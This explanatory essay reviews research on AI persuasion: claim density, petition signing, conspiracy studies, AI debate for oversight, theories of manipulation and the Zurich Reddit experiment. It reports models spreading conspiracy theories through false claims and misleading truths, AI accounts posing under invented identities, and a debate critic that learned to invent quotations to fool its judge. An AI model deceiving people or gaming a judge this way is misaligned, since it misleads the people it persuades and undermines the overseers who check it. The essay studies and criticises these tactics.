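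This is the best evidence for the explanation, because targets were randomly assigned to the constrained AI. Something about long, fast replies causes AI's advantage, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each one matters. The constraint also affected more than the supply of facts. On a 100-point scale, targets rated the constrained AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and their own learning about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt were each six or seven points lower.

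The tie also counts slightly against the claim-density explanation. The debaters made 54% more claims after coaching, but that was only about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a total of four or five. The constrained AI made about 12 and did no better. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have won, so the debaters may have been more persuasive per claim. An analysis of all the conversations in the first two experiments weakly supports this. Human persuaders were 1.4 points ahead of an AI that made the same number of claims, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 3.0.

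### How much the number of claims explains

The researchers also compared claim density with persuasive effect across 13 conditions, each either a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI. A straight-line relationship with claim density accounts for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89).

The graph uses a logarithmic scale for claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Each extra claim therefore helps less than the one before it.

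The R² of 0.89 describes a fit to averages, each taken over at least 179 conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, so the figure doesn't mean that claims account for 89% of why any one person changed their mind. The close fit also doesn't show that claims cause persuasion, because conditions with more claims usually had longer replies too, and anything that increases with length could produce a similar line.

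The fit was about as good among the AI versions alone (R² = 0.90) and among the human groups alone (0.89), so the line doesn't fit well just because it joins two clusters, people who make few claims and AI systems that make many. But there were only four human groups, and four points with no real relationship would produce an R² that high about 6% of the time.

Two other explanations, length and confident wording, did worse. In an analysis that included both, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. The AI that beat the debaters used fewer words of conviction, such as "completely", than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its advantage, although the earlier quiz experiment with Claude had suggested that AI gains from such words.

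Other differences are harder to rule out. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (UBC Science, 2025), an interview about a separate University of British Columbia experiment, reports that GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as the human persuaders. GPT-4 also gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands, agreed with people more often and was more pleasant to talk to. The human persuaders were better at asking questions. An AI that writes more has more room for help and pleasantries as well as for claims.

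### Why more claims persuade

Suppose a chatbot gives a driver 30 reasons to close the city centre to cars. Each reason might persuade the driver slightly, and the small shifts add up. Or only one reason, about children with asthma, might have any effect, in which case making many claims just raises the chance of including a persuasive one. Or the driver might not weigh the reasons and just assume that a case with 30 of them must be strong.

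The researchers say their data can't separate these explanations, but other results offer some evidence. If persuasion depended on finding the one right argument for each person, knowing more about the person should help a lot, yet personalisation helped very little. Age and party might not reveal the right argument, but some of the models also had the target's own explanation of their view, and that didn't help much either.

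There is also weak evidence against the idea that people treat quantity as a sign of strength. Opinions that people change without much thought tend to change back sooner, so if AI's long replies worked by discouraging thought, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. But months later, AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as they had. The evidence is weak because so little of the human effect was left.

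The most likely explanation therefore seems to be that small shifts add up, though all three explanations could be partly true. A better test would be to add weak claims to a strong case. These should work nearly as well as good arguments if people judge a case by its size, but add little if people weigh each claim.

### Arguing back less

People may also resist an AI less than a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some that they were talking to another participant and others that they were talking to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

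In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said this was because AI can't really hold an opinion or because its position is fixed in its programming. They apparently saw little point in arguing with something whose mind they couldn't change. But defending a view also reminds people why they hold it, so someone who doesn't bother to object may be easier to win over.

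Since only the label differed, Tomaino's result shows that believing in an AI partner can itself increase persuasion. Dolan reports a similar pattern in the GPT-4 debates, where people who believed they were debating an AI changed their opinions more. That result is harder to interpret because people had guessed what their opponent was, and some may have guessed AI because they found the arguments impressive.

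Other evidence suggests the label doesn't always matter. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports research in which talking to an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. People may be readier to defend a conspiracy theory than a preference for morning exercise, whoever they think they are arguing with.

Targets had to guess whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and they rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unconstrained one. If people argue back more when their partner seems human, slowing the AI down may have increased resistance as well as reducing the number of claims it made, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Long replies also make it harder to argue back. The AI made 37 claims in six or seven replies, or five or six at a time, so a target who answered only one left the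 rest unanswered.

### Getting people to act

Campaigns and charities usually want people to act, and packing a message with claims seems to matter much less for getting them to do so. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and protecting trees. A total of 14,779 British adults took part in two experiments. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

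Talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control conversation. In the first experiment, it also raised the average donation to the organisation by 8 pence. People donated out of bonuses of between 50 pence and £4.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase their support for a petition but the worst way to get them to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments by 20.6. An AI that could mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7. In the first experiment, facts produced about as many signatures as other approaches. Facts clearly lose their advantage when the aim is action,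 but only one experiment suggests they do worse than the alternatives.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second (0 would mean no relationship). But both experiments compared few conditions. With 15, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to just over 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any link hard to detect.

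A plausible reason why the two effects might not go together is that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Someone who already wants to protect ancient woodland doesn't need more facts about trees, but may need a push to fill in the form. So the best AI for winning over a campaign's opponents may not be the best one for getting its supporters to vote.

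It also makes Claude's victory over the charity canvassers harder to explain, because Claude's facts were about what a donation achieves, not about the issue itself. Targets rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging giving that the researchers asked about. The gap was largest, at 15 points, for help in making a concrete plan to give, and was 10 points for information about what a donation achieves. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The researchers tested a slower, briefer AI only in an experiment about opinions, so nobody knows whether Claude would have raised less money under the same limits.

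## Whether AI persuasion favours the truth

An AI that persuades by making many claims may or may not leave people better informed. Optimists argue that AI will tend to move people towards the truth, because argument helps the side with the better evidence more than the other side, and AI supplies far more argument than people can. The contests with expert humans support the claim about how much argument AI supplies, so the dispute is mostly about whether argument favours the side with the better evidence.

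The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended a version of the first premise in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He called violence a symmetric weapon because a punch hurts just as much when the attacker is in the wrong. He thought documentaries and emotional speeches were symmetric too. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a patient whose life was saved by tobacco-funded research. He considered reasoned debate asymmetric because whoever is right can usually present stronger evidence. A side that uses only symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence", when it happens to have the better speakers or film-makers.

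Alexander said that both people in such a debate must want to have it, respect each other, stick to the subject, be able to look up simple facts and accept that they might be wrong. He admitted that ideal conditions may never occur, and that this kind of debate is slow and "doesn't scale". AI removes the problem of scale, since a chatbot can argue patiently with a million people at once. But a bot told by its deployer to defend a conclusion will keep defending it whatever the other person says, so the debate fails the condition that both sides accept they might be wrong.

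In a later essay, Alexander worried that argument might favour the wrong side on some issues. For example, people might argue themselves out of a useful custom because nobody can explain why it works.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI persuasion favours the truth. In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own version of the theory with evidence. Belief fell on average by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 out of 100 would end at about 64. The effect was still there two months later. The result suggests that many believers had never heard a good answer to their particular reasons, whereas many psychologists had thought such beliefs resist evidence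 because they meet emotional needs.

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of about the same size, and *Science* was still evaluating that analysis when the notice appeared. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two independent experiments. The exact figures may change, but the effect appears reliable.

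It also appears when there is little evidence to work with. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people with conspiracy beliefs within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an AI lowered belief by about 7 points in both cases compared with a control conversation, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of the known facts.

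Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on facts and logic than it does with older theories. It more often urged people to wait for evidence, asked them questions and pointed them to credible sources. This advice is sensible when little is known, but someone defending a cover-up could give it too. Evidence that people became more sceptical of later theories was mixed. Two months later, those who had talked to the AI about the first Trump attempt had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second one. In the Kirk experiment, talking to the AI had no detectable effect on what people later believed about a church shooting in Michigan.

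### Talking people into them

In all these experiments the AI argued against the conspiracy theory. To find out whether the truth was helping, researchers also need an AI that argues for the theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested both, with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false and 2% true.

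| AI system | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
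| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The table shows changes from before to after the conversation. There was no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else. In the first two rows, the AI moved people towards the theory about as far as it moved others away from it. Claude, Grok and Gemini differed from one another, but their averages in the two directions are almost the same. For people who start out undecided, conversation with an AI seems to be about as persuasive for false claims as for true ones.

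The truth did have two advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The second advantage was in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to post it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by about 9 points, which could have been chance. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe, though nobody in the experiment posted anything.

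Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories, but hardly affected how persuasive it was when arguing against them. Part of the drop came because, under this instruction, it refused in some of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, and in others set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Together these made up 15% of such conversations. When it argued for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect.

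It managed this by misleading people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. An AI can truthfully say that the American government once ran secret experiments on its own citizens, and let the listener wrongly conclude that it now sprays them with chemicals from aeroplanes. Even when GPT-4o had permission to lie, most of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate.

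Unlike the other systems, GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in most conversations, even though the researchers told it to promote them and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in them fell by 14 points, and only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false. OpenAI's training evidently did what the instruction to be accurate had only partly done for GPT-4o.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

Conspiracy theories are an extreme case, and most deployers want to argue about something more ordinary, such as rents or taxes. In their 2025 experiments on British politics, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But most of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate:

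- Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% with other instructions.
- That version's share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive version from August 2024.
- Choosing the most promising of several draft replies lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 percentage points.

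Training open models to imitate successful conversations barely affected their persuasiveness but raised their accuracy by about 5 percentage points. With the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the share in an average condition.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of supplying more facts, rather than the reason the models persuade. A model that has to produce 25 facts instead of ten probably runs out of reliable ones and starts to guess. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments suggest the same. The share of Claude's claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's, and Claude promoted the theories at least as well.

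Even if lying doesn't help an AI persuade people, it doesn't seem to hurt much. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong links with persuasion. Targets' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of 0.05 with the actual share of inaccurate claims, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These are correlations, and a target who caught an obvious lie might well have reacted, but few targets can tell during a chat whether rents rose by 9% or 6%.

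The word "argument" therefore has two meanings in the hopeful case. In the first premise it means reasons a listener can weigh, and in the second it means claims that look like reasons. AI produces huge numbers of claims, but a listener's ability to weigh them doesn't grow to match.

### Checking three claims out of 37

In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o without safeguards made false claims 11.8% of the time when it argued against a theory and 26.5% of the time when it argued for one. Suppose two bots with those error rates argue with the same listener about whether phone masts cause cancer, and each makes 37 claims, the average for an AI in the contests with experts. The bot correctly arguing that they don't would make about four false claims, and the bot arguing that they do would make about ten.

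The listener has time to look up three claims from each bot and picks them at random. The chance that all three of the wrong bot's claims are true is 0.735³, or 40%, so the listener finds at least one false claim 60% of the time. The same calculation gives 31% for the right bot. A listener who sides with whichever bot had fewer false claims, and tosses a coin when they tie, will pick the right one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

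If both bots are instructed to use only accurate arguments, their error rates fall to 4.0% and 5.9%. The listener then catches the right bot in a falsehood 12% of the time and the wrong bot 17%, so the same rule picks the right bot only 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. The wrong bot now misleads mainly by leaving things out, which checking individual claims won't reveal. It would also be less persuasive than before, so listeners might be better off overall, though because of the bot's instructions rather than their own checking.

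### Two AIs before a judge

A listener who doesn't know which claims to check could get help from an opposing debater. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed using debates between AI systems to supervise AI that knows more than its human overseers, hoping that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right.

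*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results. Short debates in 2022 didn't help judges answer questions about a text. Later debates did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and in a 2024 experiment of that kind, making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently help.

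Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on people with strong opinions. Sixty-eight people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged whether claims about the disease were true. When two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single copy argued for a side chosen at random, the participants' accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

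Even with one advocate, GPT-4o was more persuasive when it was right. It changed the judge's answer 75% of the time when it was right and the judge had started out wrong, and 51% of the time when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. Accuracy still didn't improve, because more judges had started out right than wrong, so more of them could be talked out of a correct answer. Judges who started out wrong may also have been less sure of their answers, which would exaggerate the advantage of being right.

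Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer AI and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of no more than 100 words, the share of human judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. If there were 92 judges in the debate group, which would fit the reported percentages, the confidence interval for the 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%, so debate may have done little more than bring judges who began with false beliefs up to chance accuracy. Groups of judges did better, reaching 65.3% with a weighted vote. AI judges improved much less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

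### When the truth has an edge

In the phone-mast dispute, an opponent can show the listener which claims to check, but this helps them tell who is right only if the right bot is accurate. If each bot can recognise the other's false claims and points to three of them, all six checks find a falsehood, because the right bot made about four false claims itself. The listener then learns nothing about who is right. Standard GPT-4o made false claims only 4.5% of the time when it argued against conspiracy theories. At that rate, the right bot would make one or two false claims in 37, and the wrong bot would run out of real errors to point to. An opponent can also supply the facts that a misleading but accurate case leaves out, which the listener's own checks would miss.

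The listener still has to check what is said. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weaker AI judge if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) shows what can happen otherwise. Researchers trained AI systems through debate, with one system, Bob, criticising another's answers to maths problems. When they stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited it to fewer than fifty words, Bob learned to invent quotations from the other system instead of checking the maths, and the judge often accepted them.

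Hearing from an opponent can still help after someone has been misled. In the first conspiracy experiment, after an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI corrected its false claims. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. In an ordinary dispute, though, nobody is likely to arrange such a correction, so a person who receives a single persuasive message will probably hear the other side only if they look for it. Otherwise, the accuracy of what they read depends mainly on the deployer and on the developer who trained the model.

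Defenders of AI persuasion can reply that human advocates mislead people too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI should be compared with whatever it replaces. In the paper's experiments, some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A campaign that replaced a careless canvasser with one of the more accurate systems would probably leave voters better informed.

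However, a lower error rate doesn't always mean fewer errors. A canvasser who makes five claims and gets one wrong has an error rate of 20%. An AI that makes 37 claims and gets four wrong has a rate of 11%, but the voter hears four falsehoods instead of one, along with 33 true claims instead of four. Whether the voter ends up better informed depends on which claims they remember. The reply also depends on the AI taking a canvasser's place, but many of the people a bot can reach would otherwise have heard from nobody.

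## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A voter who hears only true claims can still end up with a false belief, as happened when AI promoted conspiracy theories using accurate statements. Many people would call that manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the word covers.

### From reasons to threats

Suppose a man wants his sister to agree that their mother should move into a care home. He could show her the doctor's report and the cost of nursing at home, which is rational persuasion because he gives her reasons she can inspect and reject. He could also tell her that the home's last free room will go on Friday, when he knows six rooms are free. This is deception, because it works by giving her a false belief.

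He could also mention, whenever she hesitates, that she was abroad when their father died. That is true but has nothing to do with whether the home is a good idea. He would be using her guilt to wear her down, which is manipulation without deception. Or he could threaten to stop paying for their mother's medicine unless she agrees. That would be coercion, because she could still think clearly but he would have left her only one acceptable option.

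In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them Google DeepMind researchers, treat deception as one kind of manipulation. They distinguish manipulation from coercion by whether the target could have resisted. They admit that people often mix methods, as when a fitness coach cites good research on exercise and also shames a client about their body.

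### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

If manipulation means going around someone's reason, then taken literally it covers only things like hypnosis and subliminal advertising, which probably don't work very well. A more useful version of the idea focuses on what the target notices. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A person who notices the influence can take it into account and resist. But most people would call a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager hides nothing.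 Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that a parent who gives in has knowingly made a bad decision, which is different from being controlled by someone else.

The philosopher Robert Noggle defended the trickery account of manipulation in 1996. It holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. Iago does this when he fills Othello with groundless suspicion. Emotional blackmail is harder for this account to explain. If a friend says she will stop speaking to you unless you lend her money, and she means it, your belief about what she will do is true and you may be right to feel worried.

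The pressure account easily covers the case of the friend. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient agrees to take it to stay on good terms with him. But the account doesn't cover Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressure when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous.

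Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers most of the examples, but it doesn't explain why one word applies to both. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible and that influences resemble the clear cases to varying degrees. For judging a particular message, it is enough to define manipulation as influence that works by deceiving a person, pressuring them or bypassing their judgement.

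Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who plays on a captured bomber's fears to find the bomb is probably justified. But on a common view, the manipulation is still a moral reason against doing it, so honest methods would be better if they worked.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways persuasion can harm people. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. A chatbot that scares a smoker into quitting with an invented medical statistic causes process harm, even though the smoker is healthier afterwards. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm, as when someone gives excellent reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

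Developers usually try to prevent bad outcomes, for example by stopping their models from encouraging self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that developers should also look at how a model persuades, partly because outcomes are hard to predict. Counting calories, for instance, may help one user but endanger another who is underweight.

Persuasion can still be dangerous when it involves no manipulation. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) imagines an AI that persuades people only by finding deals that are in their interest and showing them the evidence. It takes a small share of each deal and becomes steadily more powerful. Everyone might prefer it to have less power, but one person who refuses a deal loses the benefit and hardly slows the AI down. A rule against manipulation wouldn't help, because the AI hasn't manipulated anyone.

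### Four hard cases

Suppose a campaign's bot gives a voter 37 facts in favour of closing the city centre to cars but leaves out that shops lost customers in another city that tried this. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give the selective use of facts as an example of persuasion with no clear line between the rational and the manipulative. On Noggle's account, a campaigner who leaves out the shops' losses because they would change the voter's mind is tricking the voter, but one who sincerely believes the losses are trivial is not.

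Whether the voter knows the bot is arguing for one side also matters. Jurors know that a barrister argues for one side and that another barrister will answer. A voter can make the same allowance for a bot that says it works for the campaign. If the bot calls itself a neutral guide to the ballot, the same 37 facts are misleading.

Giving someone a large number of facts is harder to object to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who doesn't want them, and calls this excessive but apparently not manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues are stricter, and don't count reasons as rational persuasion if the listener can't understand the technical language they're given in. The same could be said of reasons that arrive faster than anyone can weigh them, although a voter can reread a text chat later.

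Suppose a bot learns from a voter's posts that her son has asthma, and tells her about exhaust fumes near his school. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky of the mechanisms they study, and point out that good arguments should be relevant to the listener. It starts to manipulate her when it exaggerates the danger, for instance by describing one child's death as if such deaths were common. Graphic warnings about smoking also frighten people, but they don't exaggerate the danger.

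On the hidden-influence account, even the accurate argument about fumes might be manipulative, because the mother doesn't know why the bot brought up asthma. This standard seems too strict if the fumes could hurt her son. She has a better reason to object to the campaign reading her posts to find out about him.

In the third case, the man sends his sister a chatbot's argument about the care home as if he had written it. If the argument is sound, he hasn't misled her about the home, because she can check it whoever wrote it. But he has deceived her about himself, since she may think he spent an evening considering their mother's needs and answer with a patience she wouldn't show a machine. Hiding the AI doesn't necessarily make the argument more persuasive. People in Tomaino's experiments changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI.

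An invented author is worse, because the false identity often serves as evidence. "I worked in that home for ten years, and the staff were kind" is a reason to trust the staff only if the speaker really worked there. The rest of the argument may be sound, but the sister can't tell how much of her confidence rests on the false part. This is manipulation on both the hidden-influence and trickery accounts. El-Sayed and colleagues put false identities and fake expertise in their highest-risk category.

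### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments under invented identities on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The forum has almost four million users, and those who post an opinion can award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

The researchers describe their method in an abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. Language models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher read it, and then an account that looked like an ordinary user's posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, which the researchers randomly divided between three conditions:

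| Condition | What the models had to work with | Replies that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% (12 to 23) |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13 to 25) |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on earlier replies that had won deltas | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Human users, for comparison | | 3% (2 to 3) |

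A delta is a public statement that someone's view has changed, but nobody asked the posters months later whether the change had lasted. The researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, which left only 478 posts. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's reported success rates are too high.

The human rate is a low standard because it includes hastily written replies, so a comparison with individual users is more informative. The personalised replies succeeded more often than those of 98% of the forum's experts, whom the researchers defined as active users with at least 30 earlier deltas. Personal facts made almost no difference, as in the experiments on British politics.

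The accounts also used false identities. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum's moderators list comments from accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. None of the conditions tested the effect of these identities, so we can't tell how many deltas depended on them. The researchers reported that users never suggested that AI had written the comments, although Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms.

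The researchers also gave one of their models false information. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for guessing users' personal details stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in late April. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". The moderators replied that they would have refused permission and the forum is "a decidedly human space". They filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication.

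The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but said the risks were minimal and the findings were too important to suppress. Its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* adds that, according to the university, the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the study.

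Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Their preliminary findings went offline, though copies survive.

The posters had asked for arguments, as the researchers said, but they had asked on a forum that promised them human opponents, and they hadn't agreed to hear from an invented rape victim. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that researchers have to inform participants even about small risks, because people who take part in research are providing a service.

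Even if the importance of the research could outweigh the deception, it matters whether there was an honest alternative. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method wouldn't have answered the same question, because OpenAI paid people to rate the arguments and didn't test whether the arguments changed forum users' minds.

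A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) suggested a better approach, based on the work of the ethicist Sissela Bok. The researchers could have asked members beforehand whether they would accept this general kind of deception for research, without saying when it would happen. The commenter expected most members to say no, but didn't think that excused the researchers from asking.

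### When the AI chooses the trick

The Zurich researchers share responsibility for the invented rape victim because they read every comment before it was posted, even though they said they wrote none themselves. Other cases are less clear. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for the most convincing letter it can write about a broken boiler, and the chatbot adds that the cold has put the tenant's baby in hospital. The tenant has no baby, so a tenant who reads the letter and sends it is lying. If the chatbot invents a housing regulation instead, the tenant may believe it and send the letter in good faith. The landlord is misled either way, so the process harm doesn't depend on who is to blame.

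If manipulation requires an intention, and neither the tenant nor the chatbot has the right kind, then nobody has manipulated the landlord, which is hard to accept. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this conclusion by defining manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. On this view, a system trained only to change minds is manipulative even if it intends nothing, because its training rewards whatever persuades people, whether or not the reasons are good.

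Marcia Baron, another philosopher, argues that people can manipulate others by being reckless about how they try to get their way. A tenant who doesn't check the regulation may be a little reckless. A campaign that lets a bot hold thousands of conversations and reads none of them is much more reckless. The developer may share the blame, particularly if it rewarded the model for persuasion without checking how this affected the model's accuracy.

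Jones and Bergen suggest a way to study deception without deciding what a model believes or intends. They call a system strategically deceptive if it can produce true statements when its instructions or rewards favour truth, but produces false ones when they favour falsehood. GPT-4o came close to meeting this definition in the conspiracy experiments, where it made far fewer false claims once the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. Many of its false claims were therefore avoidable, which makes them harder to excuse than mistakes it would have made under any instructions.

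### The disclosure test

A deployer can apply the disclosure test before sending a message without settling these debates. The test is whether the method would still work if the target knew about it, and whether the persuader would be content for the target to know. The first part reflects Alan Strudler's view that a method is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it. The second is close to Radim Belohrad's idea that manipulators always pretend to have intentions other than their real ones.

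The argument about asthma passes the first part of the test if the fumes really are dangerous. The mother could learn why the bot had mentioned the fumes and still worry about them. The campaign might not want to admit that it had read her posts, which suggests that the snooping is the real problem. The invented rape victim fails both parts of the test.

The Zurich researchers' statement that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible is harder to interpret. Posters might have found the arguments less convincing if they had known that AI wrote them, which would show that the arguments depended on secrecy. But the moderators would also have removed the comments for breaking the rules, however good the arguments were.

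The test misses manipulation that happens in the open. A nagging teenager doesn't mind if the parent knows what is going on, and the nagging still works. So the deployer should also ask whether the target can say no without being punished.

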